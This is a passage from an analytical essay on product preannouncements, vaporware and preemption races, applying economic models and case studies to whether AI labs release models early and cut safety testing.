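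Bayus, Jain and Rao also tested their theory on data about 123 products. The theory's weak point is its assumption that firms are penalised for late products, which Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) criticised in *Vaporware* as ad hoc. Without that penalty, nothing in the model stops the slowest firm from also announcing a release in six months.

*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) assumes no penalty for false announcements. In its model, an established firm sells a durable product and may have a new version ready for the next period. A rival would lose money if it entered the market against the new version, but would make money if there were none. Only the established firm knows whether the new version exists, though everyone knows how likely it is.

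The rival can observe both the firm's sales and its claims. If the rival already knew the truth, a firm with no new version would sell to 5/11 of the market in the first period, and a firm with one would sell to half. A firm without a new version therefore needs to sell only slightly more than it would like to pass for a firm with one. Haan proved that the two kinds of firm cannot behave differently in equilibrium. Both claim to have a new version, so the claim carries no information.

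The rival may stay out even though it knows that some firms bluff, because it can only estimate how likely a bluff is. If entry costs 60% of what the rival would earn against a firm with no new version, it enters only when it puts the chance of a bluff above 60%.

Customers lose by this because they buy the old product without knowing whether a new version will soon replace it, and because the rival that stayed out would have pushed prices down. By the formulas in Haan's *Supplemental Materials for "Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence"*, if half of all firms have a new version, customers get nearly 6% less benefit than they would if they could see which firms had one. Customers might still gain over a longer period, because a firm whose research fails can bluff and keep its rival out. This makes research less risky, so some firms will invest that otherwise would not.

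### What a reputation for honesty is worth

Choi and colleagues found a penalty that arises by itself when a firm has another product to sell later. In their model, a firm develops two products, one after the other, and learns whether each is good or poor before its customers do. Customers choose between buying an existing product now and waiting for the new one. The firm earns more if more people wait, whatever the new product's quality, so a firm with only one product to sell would always call it good, and customers would ignore the claim.

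Firms also differ in research ability, which the model represents as the chance that any given product turns out good. Only the firm knows this chance, which is called its type. Once customers have the first product, they compare it with what the firm told them and revise their estimate of the firm's type. If the firm lied, fewer of them will wait for the second product. That hurts able firms most, because they are more likely to have a good second product and would earn more from each customer who waits. So when the first product is poor, firms whose type is above some cut-off admit it, and the rest lie.

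A numerical example that fits their equations shows where the cut-off comes from. In it, firms' chances of a good product are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the second product matters as much as the first. A firm earns 11 from each customer who waits if the product is good and 7 if it is poor. If customers were certain that the product was good, 63 more of them would wait than if they were certain it was poor. Between those extremes, the number who wait rises steadily with their confidence that the product is good.

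The cut-off is then 50%, so half of all firms would call their product good whether or not it is. Customers know this, and when they hear the claim they put the chance that it is true at 57%. That persuades 36 extra customers to wait, so a firm that lies about a poor product earns 36 × 7 = 252 more now. When the product arrives, customers realise that the firm lied and is therefore in the weaker half. They put the chance that its second product will be good at 22%, compared with 67% for an honest firm, so honesty brings 28 more customers for the second product.

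| Firm's chance of a good product | Gain now from lying | Later gain from honesty | What it says about a poor first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 252 | 28 × 8 = 224 | That it is good |
| 50% | 252 | 28 × 9 = 252 | Either |
| 75% | 252 | 28 × 10 = 280 | That it is poor |

Announcing a good product here raises customers' estimate only slightly, from 50% to 57%. Choi and colleagues proved that customers still benefit on average from such announcements, because they allow for some lies and the honest admissions help them choose. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*, found that this remains true when each user's benefit depends on how many others use the product. They suggested that Farrell and Saloner's result was gloomier because the stranded owners in that earlier model had bought without knowing that a new product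 was coming.

More future business makes firms more honest. In the example, even the weakest firm tells the truth once the second product matters more than three times as much as the first. A longer series of products can have the same effect. But announcements about the last product are always worthless, because no later customers can punish a lie. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm cashing in on its reputation for telling the truth, and a firm has most reason to do that when it won't need the reputation again.

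### When silence pays

*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models an established firm and a possible rival who are both uncertain whether a new product will find a market. Each has a private forecast. If the firm announces a product, the rival is discouraged because it would face competition, but also encouraged because the firm evidently expects people to buy the product. The better the firm is at forecasting, the more encouraging its announcement is.

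Suppose a rival has no forecast of its own and thinks there is a 50% chance that the market exists. If it exists, the rival would earn 10 alone or 6 alongside the established firm. Entering costs 3.9. The established firm develops the product only if its own forecast is favourable.

Suppose first that the firm's forecasts are right 60% of the time. A rival that trusted the firm would expect to earn 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 after an announcement and would stay out. After silence, it would expect to earn 0.4 × 10 = 4 and would enter. A firm with no product therefore has a reason to announce one. If every firm announces, the rival learns nothing from the announcement, expects to earn 3.8 and still stays out.

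If the firm's forecasts are right 90% of the time, the rival would expect 5.4 after a trusted announcement and enter, but would expect only 1 after silence. Now even a firm that is developing the product prefers to hide it. When every firm keeps quiet, the rival expects 3.2 and stays out. Ofek and Turut call this strategy suddenware, because the product appears without warning.

In this model, firms tell the truth, even with no penalty for lying, when they forecast well and have a lot to gain from customers who wait. A firm with a product announces it even though this will attract a rival. According to *Technical Appendix for Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (2012), the rival has an extra reason to enter because it can also compete for the waiting customers. A firm without a product keeps quiet because announcing one would attract the rival, and the firm would have nothing to sell to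 the customers who had waited.

### What makes an announcement credible

| Model | What outsiders can't see | Who makes false announcements | What keeps other firms honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Saloner | Nothing that matters | Nobody | Honesty is an assumption |
| Bayus, Jain and Rao | Development cost | Firms with intermediate costs | A penalty for missing the date |
| Haan | Whether a new version exists | Every firm without one | Nothing |
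| Choi and colleagues | Research ability and product quality | Weaker firms with a poor product | The next product's customers |
| Ofek and Turut | Market forecasts and development plans | Poor forecasters with no product, if waiting customers are worth little | The rival that an announcement attracts |

Which firms lie depends on how lying is punished. A penalty that grows with the delay hurts the slowest firm most, which is why the liars in the Bayus example are in the middle. Losing a reputation does the most harm to a firm with good products on the way, so the weakest firms lie most readily. Levy's model can reverse the Bayus pattern. If customers are trusting at first but turn suspicious after one broken promise, the slowest firm claims the earliest date and the middle firm tells the truth. The middle firm has an upgrade coming soon, and customers who had caught it lying would not pay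 extra in anticipation of that upgrade. The slowest firm has less to lose, and it keeps the customers it won by lying.

In Ofek and Turut's model, a rival that could see the market clearly would have nothing to learn from the established firm's forecast of demand. It would learn from an announcement only about the competition it faced, so the announcement could no longer attract it by revealing demand. The firm would then have less reason to hide a real product and more reason to announce one that did not exist. Announcements can therefore still be dishonest when the audience knows the market well but does not know the firm's plans.

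Firms can also make an announcement credible by committing money. emlyon business school contrasts Coca-Cola, which said in 2005 that it would add new flavours but gave no details, with Netflix, which announced in 2011 that it had agreed to pay $1 billion to stream series such as *Gossip Girl*. Coca-Cola could have dropped its plan without losing money, while Netflix would have wasted a great deal. But spending mainly proves that a firm intends to deliver, which was enough for Netflix because the series already existed. Anthropic's $900 billion of spending commitments are good evidence that it means to train larger models, but much weaker evidence that those models will be better than OpenAI's.

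### Disbelief as a reason to release

Together these models suggest that disbelief in announcements could push AI labs to release. This is an inference, since none of the economists considered a firm that ships a dangerous product to prove that the product exists. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak lab, being thought strong was worth 10, and an early release reduced the strong lab's payoff by 2. If outsiders believed a plain statement, the strong lab would get 10 without releasing anything. If they discounted the statement by more than a fifth, it would do better to release early and get 8. Other labs' exaggerations, by making outsiders doubt such statements, would then have contributed to any harm from the release.

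Customers can create the same pressure. People who chat with an AI model gain little from how many others use it, so an announcement is less likely to tip the whole market than it was with word processors. But large companies are slow to change suppliers once they have signed a contract, so a lab whose model is two months from ready would like them to wait. The lab can finish its tests if they believe its announcement, but if they have heard too many such promises, it has to show them a working model before they sign with someone else.

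A lab that outsiders don't believe could also say nothing. OpenAI's long silence about o1, its early reasoning model, resembles suddenware. Announcing or releasing the model would have helped competitors, who would have taken OpenAI's interest as a sign that the approach worked. A lab with a string of recent successes may not need to prove anything, because outsiders will assume it has something good in development, as Haan's rival does. Disbelief should therefore put the most pressure on a lab that needs money soon and has no recent success.

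AI's short product cycles, like the few weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, ought to reduce the pressure to release early. A customer who believed a false claim about next month's model would soon find out, and the lab would soon want that customer to believe its claims about the following model. Choi and colleagues' reasoning implies that labs should be fairly honest about products they are about to sell, and that outsiders should mostly believe them. A lab could then spend a few more weeks on testing without much damage to its reputation. The exception is a lab that cares unusually strongly about its reputation on one particular day, such as the day it sells shares. That lab is more like a firm selling its last product, although it will probably need investors again, and the law punishes false statements to them.

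A false claim about a product can hurt a lab's reputation only if people eventually see the product. A lab that says it has built a model too dangerous to release may never have to show it to anyone, so the public may never learn whether the claim is true. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were easier to judge because the public got a model of the same class soon after the selected partners did. If Anthropic had decided never to release such a model to the public, people who suspected it of boasting would have had to rely on the partners' accounts. Disbelief may therefore put the most pressure on a lab when it has the best safety reasons to hold a model back.

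Choi and colleagues assume that customers can't enforce a firm's promises in court, partly because new features are hard to describe precisely in advance. Public benchmarks, standard tests on which anyone can compare models, reduce this problem because a score is precise. If a lab announces 80% and the released model gets 60% on the same test, everyone can see that the claim was wrong. But when the lab runs the test itself, outsiders can check the score only after the release, so benchmarks make lies easier to punish without making announcements much easier to verify at the time. An independent tester with access to the unreleased model could verify the score straight away, though customers might still suspect that the lab had trained the model to do well on that test, and want to try it on their own work.

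Independent testing could also help show whether labs release early because their claims aren't believed. If so, labs that let a trusted tester confirm their claims should be able to wait longer than equally capable labs that don't. If both groups release equally early, the pressure probably comes from revenue or competition for customers, and more credible announcements would do little to delay releases.

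## What studies of preannounced products found

Software products often came out late in the 1980s and 1990s. Bayus, Jain and Rao, who modelled firms that announce false dates to deter rivals, also compared promised and actual release dates for 123 software products from 1985 to 1995. On average, the products came out 3.5 months late. According to Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan's *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), 47% of them were more than three months late.

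### Deception or optimism

How late a product shipped was unrelated to how far in advance the firm had announced its release date. Bayus, Jain and Rao took this as a sign that some firms had announced dates they did not expect to meet. If firms were honestly trying to predict, a product promised for next year should slip further than one promised for next month, because more can go wrong in a year. A firm that names an early date to deter a rival isn't trying to predict the release date, so its dates need not get more accurate as the release approaches.

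But optimism could produce the same pattern. If managers always forget to allow for the last round of bug fixing, which takes about three months, they will miss a date set two months ahead by as much as a date set a year ahead, without intending to deceive anyone. Firms may also announce furthest in advance when they are surest of their schedule, which would hide any tendency for long forecasts to be less accurate.

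Wu and colleagues used answers from 113 managers, typically heads of marketing, at firms that made computer hardware, software or telecommunications equipment. Each manager described the firm's most recent preannounced product and the motives for announcing it early. About 70% of the products were late, by 9.3 weeks on average. Delays were longer when the firm had announced the product to forestall or respond to a competitor.

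Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for that result plausible: the firms were deliberately deceptive, or a competitor startled them into announcing products they had barely planned. Only 16% of the managers they contacted returned the survey, and those with the most embarrassing delays may have been the least willing to answer. Still, the finding gives outsiders a rough reason to trust an AI lab's promised release date less if the lab announces it in the same week as a rival's launch.

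### Customers who waited for DIVX

In September 1997 Circuit City, then the leading US seller of home electronics, announced DIVX, a type of disc that customers would pay to watch for 48 hours at a time. The discs required a DIVX player, which could also play ordinary DVDs. DVD players had been on sale for only a few months, and several large film studios had promised to support DIVX, so buyers had reason to fear choosing the wrong format. DIVX did not go on sale nationally for another year.

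In *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, Dranove and Gandal (2003) studied monthly sales of DVD players from April 1997 to June 2000, allowing for price, season and the supply of films. They estimated that the announcement of DIVX, a rival format, reduced sales by about 20% for the rest of 1997. The estimate is shaky, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. It also depends on four months around the DVD player's first Christmas, so there were no earlier Christmas sales to compare them with. For comparison, sales grew by 56% between the third and fourth quarters of 1997 and by 87% between the same quarters of 1998. Many undecided buyers also wrote on internet forums that they would wait to see which format won.

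The effect did not last. In January 1998 Circuit City demonstrated a prototype and admitted that even test sales would not begin until the summer. Fears of a format war then faded. The company abandoned DIVX in June 1999, after investing more than $207 million in it. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether Circuit City had announced early to hurt DVD or had sincerely expected to be ready sooner, though either would equally mislead a customer deciding whether to wait.

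### What investors reward and punish

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2006), in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value*, measured share returns over a longer period than the few days that most such studies cover. They used calendar-time portfolios, a method that involves forming an imaginary portfolio each month of all the firms that recently made a preannouncement and comparing its return with that of shares with similar risk. Preannouncements raised share prices in the short run only if the firm gave specific details of the product. In the long run, returns were higher for firms that kept updating investors on the product's progress. However, a firm whose project is going well has more progress to report, so the updates may not have caused the higher returns.

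Investors may reward an announcement without judging the product well. Berk Talay, Billur Akdeniz and Ahmet Kirca studied 208 vehicles that carmakers preannounced in the United States between 2001 and 2014. The carmaker's initial share price reaction correctly predicted whether the vehicle would succeed only 48% to 55% of the time, according to MSUToday's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017). For example, General Motors' shares rose when it announced the Chevrolet SSR, a pickup truck with a folding hardtop, but few people bought one and the company dropped it after three years.

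Investors' immediate reaction was right 89% of the time for vehicles that were modest improvements on earlier ones, and 50% of the time for radically new ones. Investors also did better when the announcement was detailed and truthful. In the American Marketing Association's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), the researchers warn that the belief that investors judge well immediately affects how companies plan their marketing and set budgets. An AI lab's managers could make the same mistake by taking a jump in the share price as proof that a new kind of model is worth rushing out.

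Missing a release date has a clearer effect. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) studied 101 firms that publicly admitted a product would be late. Around the day of the admission, their market value fell by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, after allowing for how their shares would normally have moved.

A later doctoral study, *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays*, covered 195 delays at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Their shares fell only 0.98% over three days. One product usually matters less to a very large company, which may explain much of the difference. Shares had risen 0.52% around 95 earlier announcements of the delayed products, too little to rule out chance. Since every product in the study was eventually late, investors may already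 have doubted some of the dates.

Neither study of delays can show that share prices fell because firms broke a promise. A delay also postpones sales, and news of it may reveal problems that investors had not suspected. But a firm that never announced a date can finish late without having to admit it, and its shares will not fall on a particular day as a result. Announcing a date therefore exposes a firm to a loss that its managers can foresee.

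### What the law punishes

In January 1969 the US government sued IBM, which by the government's count held 74% of the market for general-purpose digital computers. One charge was that IBM had announced new models for markets where it faced strong competition "when it knew that it was unlikely" to produce them on time (Dale, 1969, *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market*). Control Data, a smaller computer maker, had sued IBM a month earlier, and Time wrote in *Computers* that this suit might at least discourage premature announcements. Control Data settled in 1973, when IBM agreed to sell it a data-processing subsidiary.

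The government's own case against IBM lasted until 1982. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), the government wanted to break IBM up and also objected to "fighting machines", computers that IBM allegedly priced low and announced early to keep customers from buying a competitor's. William Baxter, the official who dropped the case, called the evidence of unlawful practices "very, very weak". The court never decided whether IBM's announcements had been illegal.

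Vaporware came up again in 1995, when Judge Stanley Sporkin was deciding whether to approve a settlement between the government and Microsoft. The government had sued over Microsoft's software licences, and the settlement did not mention preannouncements. Sporkin had seen self-evaluations by two Microsoft employees. One listed "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" as an achievement; Turbo was a rival's programming software. The other described a plan to reduce the advantage that Borland, a competitor, would gain by being first. Microsoft's lawyer argued that an announcement was vaporware only if no product existed at all, and said he would advise the company to continue the practice.

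In his *Memorandum Opinion*, Sporkin refused to approve the settlement, partly because of these announcements. He reasoned that customers are reluctant to leave an operating system that most people already use, so Microsoft could keep them from trying a better one by promising that its own would soon be as good. The government had told him that preannouncements are lawful unless they are knowingly false and help a firm gain or keep market power. In its *Memorandum of the United States of America* (1995), which answered his questions about vaporware, the government added that it knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement had that effect. It also cited a 1953 case in which a company escaped antitrust liability even though it never released the product it had announced.

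In June 1995 the appeals court reversed Sporkin's ruling in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1995) and sent the case to another judge, with instructions to approve the settlement. The software industry's main trade association added a prohibition on strategic preannouncements to its competition principles in 1998, but such principles don't have the force of law.

Companies have paid more often for misleading investors or consumers about what a product could already do. In 2021 the truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle the US securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors about its technology. Its video showed a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 after the consumer regulator alleged that it had never tested whether its AI performed as well as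 a human lawyer.

An AI lab without market power therefore faces little antitrust risk if its model is late, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong is generally lawful. The law discourages false claims that a model is ready or already has some ability. But a lab can comply with these rules by cutting its tests short and releasing the model on the promised day.

### How an announced date can shorten testing

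If announcing specific details raises a firm's share price, the firm has a reason to name a release date, and it loses money if it misses that date. When earlier work overruns, the remaining work has to fit into less time. Testing is the most likely to be cut short, because it comes last and customers can't see how much of it the firm did.

Suppose a lab's announcement is worth 5 if it promises a model on June 30, but only 2 if it promises one "this summer". The tests turn out to need three more weeks. The lab would lose 5 by missing June 30, but only 3, in repairs and lost customers, by skipping the remaining tests, so it skips them. Outsiders lose 6 as a result. If the lab had promised only "this summer", it would have lost 1 in delayed sales by waiting, and it would have finished the tests.

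| | Value of announcement | Cost to lab of waiting | Cost to lab of skipping tests | Lab's choice | Lab's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "June 30" | 5 | 5 | 3 | Skip tests | 2 |
| "This summer" | 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait | 1 |

The lab does better by naming the day even if it knows the tests will overrun, because most of the harm from skipping them falls on outsiders. If the lab bore that harm too, its loss from skipping the tests would be 9, and it would either choose the vaguer promise or leave itself more time. It could also announce July 31 and be ready early, but that date would impress investors less, especially if a rival had promised its own model for June.

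None of the studies measured whether firms cut testing to meet a date. The closest evidence comes from a survey by Wu and colleagues, who found shorter delays at firms whose top managers insisted on punctuality. They found weaker evidence of the same effect at firms whose business partners could punish them for being late. Those firms may have cut testing or simply planned better. Most firms in the survey missed their dates anyway, as did all 101 firms that Hendricks and Singhal studied, so the pressure of an announced date is often too weak to force a release.

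### Four AI products announced early

| Product | Announced | Expected release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | February 2024 | No date at first; later "this year" | Released December 2024 |
| A more personal Siri, Apple's voice assistant | June 2024 | Within the following year | Postponed in March 2025; still unreleased at the end of 2025 |
| o3, OpenAI's reasoning model | December 2024 | Shortly after the end of January 2025 | Released April 2025 |
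| Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama model | April 2025 | No date | Still unreleased at the end of 2025 |

Apple was under the most pressure to keep its promise, because it had used the new Siri in advertisements for the iPhone 16, but it still postponed the release. Bloomberg reported that a Siri executive had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Customers and shareholders then sued Apple, claiming it had misled them. Apple chose a public delay over releasing an assistant whose mistakes millions of people would have noticed. This case is poor evidence of what a company would do about a fault that its customers were unlikely to notice, such as a weak filter against misuse.

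Meta also chose to delay Behemoth. It announced the model while still training it, and published test results in which the model beat leading competitors on several science and mathematics benchmarks. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had put off the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had not announced a release date, but it had raised outsiders' expectations.

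Announcing Sora early may even have made it easier for OpenAI to delay its release. OpenAI published striking videos in February 2024, when only selected artists and safety testers could use the model, and released it ten months later. The videos let OpenAI demonstrate its lead to investors and job candidates without an immediate general release, and the vague promise of "this year" left room for more testing. The announcement did not hold back competitors, several of which released their own video generators that summer.

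The evidence from o3 is more worrying. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December 2024 that the model would follow soon after a smaller version due at the end of January. In February he cancelled its separate release, and on April 4 he reversed that decision and promised it within a couple of weeks. It came out twelve days later. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks. The December promise does not explain the short testing period well, since OpenAI had already missed that date by more than two months. The April promise might explain it, but OpenAI may have chosen both the date and the short testing period because it was in a hurry for other reasons.

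In at least three of these four cases, the developer was willing to disappoint people who were waiting, and only the o3 case shows any sign that a public date shortened testing. Four famous cases can't establish how often that happens, but they suggest that a date two weeks away is more dangerous than one six months away, because a lab that has just made a promise has no new reason to give for breaking it.

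### How AI differs from packaged software

In the 1990s, a software company shipped its product on disks and had to send out new ones to correct a serious mistake, so it had a strong reason to finish testing first. An AI lab that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user within hours, so it may see less reason to delay a release to look for faults. But a correction doesn't help someone if a criminal has already used the model to steal their money.

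A lab also has more freedom to decide what counts as the product it promised. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was not the same model it had shown in December. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics, scored the released version at about 10%. OpenAI had reported more than 25% in December, using much more computing power. This freedom can make a release safer if a lab meets its date with a weaker or more restricted model. It also makes a broken promise harder to recognise, because the name and the date may both match what the lab announced.

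An AI lab also loses fewer sales by announcing a product early than a computer maker does. Wu and colleagues recount that Osborne Computer went bankrupt after it announced its next computer and customers stopped buying the current one. People who pay for an AI model monthly or per use can switch to the new one when it arrives, so they have less reason to stop paying in the meantime.

On the other hand, AI models become outdated much faster. A model that was 3.5 months late, the average in the software study, might arrive after rivals had released newer ones, and might no longer show that the lab was ahead. Long delays therefore hurt a lab more than they hurt a maker of word processors, even if nobody remembers the original promise.

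The harm from meeting an announced release date can also be harder to undo. Meta had let anyone download its earlier Llama models. If a developer releases a model that way to meet a deadline and later finds a dangerous ability that another month of testing would have revealed, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

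## Preemption: releasing first at the expense of quality

A lab may release a model too early even if everyone already knows how good the lab is, because a rival might otherwise win the customers first. Preemption of this kind and signalling can each explain many of the same early releases.

### How the threat of a rival brings the date forward

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting it falls over time, so each firm saves money by waiting. But the firm that adopts first earns extra profit until its rival adopts it too.

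Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, had analysed this choice for firms that fix their dates in advance. One firm adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early one does better. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms watch and react to each other. The late firm would then rather adopt just before the early one, which would in turn want to move earlier still. The first adoption date keeps moving earlier until the added expense of adopting early cancels the whole advantage of being first, and both firms earn the same.

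Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, give an example in which a firm earns 440 a year while it alone has the technology and 300 once its rival has it too. By their formulas, a firm that did not fear preemption would adopt after 11.4 years. The race brings the first adoption forward to 10.1 years. The other firm adopts after 13 years, since nobody can preempt it any more.

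Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait instead of racing and adopt together at a later date that suits them better.

### Two labs and one market

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this reasoning to two AI labs that start work at the same time. A model's quality after time t is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards 1. A higher γ means faster progress. The labs discount later income at a rate r. The first to release gets a share α of the market, and the other gets 1 − α. A lab that releases at time t therefore receives discounted income of e^(−rt) × q(t) × its share.

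A lab with no rival has the whole market, so it only has to weigh better quality against delay. At time t, a little more work improves the model at the rate γe^(−γt), while waiting costs r(1 − e^(−γt)). The lab should release when these are equal. That happens when e^(−γt) = r/(γ + r), so the best date is

t = ln((γ + r)/r)/γ.

With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the lab releases the model at time ln 11, or about 2.40, when its quality is 0.91. If time is in years, the lab works for about 29 months. After discounting for the delay, the release is worth 0.715 to the lab.

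When two labs compete, the one that releases second can't lose any more market share, so it also waits until 2.40 and receives (1 − α) × 0.715, which is 0.215 if α is 0.7. The lab that releases first, at time t, receives 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). Very early on this is less than 0.215, because 70% of the market for a poor model is worth less than 30% of the market for a good one. The two amounts are equal at about 0.38. At any later date each lab would rather release first than second, so each tries to release just before the other, and the first release moves up to 0.38. This is less than five months in, when the model's quality is only 0.32.

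| First lab's share of the market | First release | Quality at first release | Worth to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Giving the first lab to release 55 percent of the market instead of half cuts the time before the first release by more than half. Around 2.40, the gain from an extra week of work almost equals the loss from a week's delay, so a lab gives up very little by releasing somewhat earlier, and a few more customers are enough reason to do it. Both labs end up poorer than if they had waited and shared the market equally.

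The race has a far bigger effect in Qi's model than in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's example, where it brought the first adoption forward by only about a ninth. The main reason is that the advantage lasts longer. The extra profit in their example ends when the second firm adopts, whereas Qi's first lab keeps 70% of the market forever, even after its rival offers an AI model nearly three times as good.

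AI customers don't seem very loyal. Within weeks of its launch, Astra overtook Claude Fable in the business spending that Ramp tracks, although Fable had been on sale since June. Being first is probably still worth something to a lab, but much less than a permanent 70%.

Being first may even be a disadvantage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that a company entering a market later can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. They argue that competition could lead AI companies to neglect safety, but describe this as a pessimistic scenario that requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage.

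### Better models can be more dangerous

Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, and uses (1 − q)² for the harm in the worked example. If harm counts as much as the benefit to customers, the best release date for society is 2.64. A lab without rivals chooses 2.40, which is nearly as late, so almost all the haste in this model comes from competition.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever makes a model more useful also makes it safer. This is reasonable for some faults. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is both more useful and less dangerous. But a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also more useful to criminals.

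Suppose instead that harm equals the model's capability times the share of dangerous requests its filters miss. A lab that releases at 0.38, with a capability of 0.32 and filters that miss 70%, causes harm of 0.22. If it waits until its capability is 0.91 and its filters miss only 10%, the harm falls to 0.09. If the filters still miss 40%, the harm rises to 0.36. Waiting makes the public safer only if the lab spends enough of the time on safeguards. A race could also do some good by bringing out a model too weak to be of much use to criminals, which would give everyone time to prepare for stronger ones.

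The assumption also hides the fact that a lab that cared only about profit would skip safety work that protects only third parties, even if it had no competitors.

### What the second lab would do

Qi's payoffs imply that one lab releases a poor model early and the other releases a good one much later, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's race. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and get 0.153 each, but either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. This contradicts Qi's statement that both labs release at the early date.

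How bad the race is depends on whether both labs release early or only one does. By Qi's formula for the benefit to society, two early releases come to −0.59, which is worse than if neither lab had released anything. One early release and one late one come to about +0.06.

A fast lab can wait longer to release if its rival is slower than if its rival is an equal. It will decide by comparing its own rewards for leading and following, and it only has to release before its rival would find it worthwhile to lead. If the rival works half as fast and α is 0.7, that date is 0.62 instead of 0.38, and the fast lab's model will have reached a quality of 0.46. This agrees with Buck and Anders' guess that a lab far enough ahead would keep its models secret for longer. Qi concludes that the fast lab would release even earlier than against an equal, but only by comparing the fast lab's reward for leading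 with the slow lab's reward for following.

In Qi's model, adding labs brings the first release forward, but only because the leader keeps the same share while the others divide the rest. The release date depends on the ratio of the leader's share to a follower's. If a third lab took customers from the other two in proportion to their shares, the date would not change. So whether an extra competitor makes a race worse depends on whose customers it takes.

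### Rushed work in structural biology

No one has measured how preemption affects the quality of AI models, but economists have measured its effect on the quality of scientific research, where the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully a team worked, regardless of the protein's importance.

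Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. They used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams working on the more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race with another team. They finished about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, but their structures, which were the ones other scientists most wanted to use, averaged 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

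Any extra difficulty in working on important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. The gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty. Most of the gap also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed was then too small to rule out chance.

Hill and Stein's best test of whether difficulty explains the poor quality uses groups publicly funded to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the explanation, the groups' work should have suffered just as much on the promising proteins, but it suffered less. In a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran with researchers in several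 fields, those who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The reward for winning these races is modest. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they got less attention than the winners. This fits Qi's model, where a modest advantage for being first is enough to make everyone hurry.

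Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI lab can usually improve a hurried model for much less than it would cost to train a new one, which makes hurrying more attractive. A careless team of biologists also risks embarrassment, because any biologist can look up a structure's scores, but outsiders can't easily see how well an AI lab tested its model. Competition might therefore reduce safety testing even more than it reduces the quality of protein structures.

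### Rivals whose progress nobody can see

The biologists did not know how far along their competitors were, and often did not know whether they had any. AI labs are in a similar position because each can see its rivals' releases but not their unfinished models. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models races of this kind, in which each researcher has a breakthrough in private and decides how long to develop it before publishing.

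They found that getting better at discovering ideas and getting better at developing them have contrasting effects on the quality of research. This is probably because a researcher whose rivals make discoveries faster has more reason to fear that one is about to publish, while a researcher who develops ideas faster can do more before publishing. AI tools might have both effects on labs. A tool that speeds up the search for better training methods would make each lab more afraid of its rivals, while one that speeds up testing would let a lab check more before it releases.

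Bobtcheff and colleagues found that when researchers differ in ability, those who discover ideas faster also let them mature for longer. This is further reason to doubt that the leading lab is under the most pressure. A lab that is slightly behind and believes it can catch up may be more inclined than the leader to cut corners.

### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had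 gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

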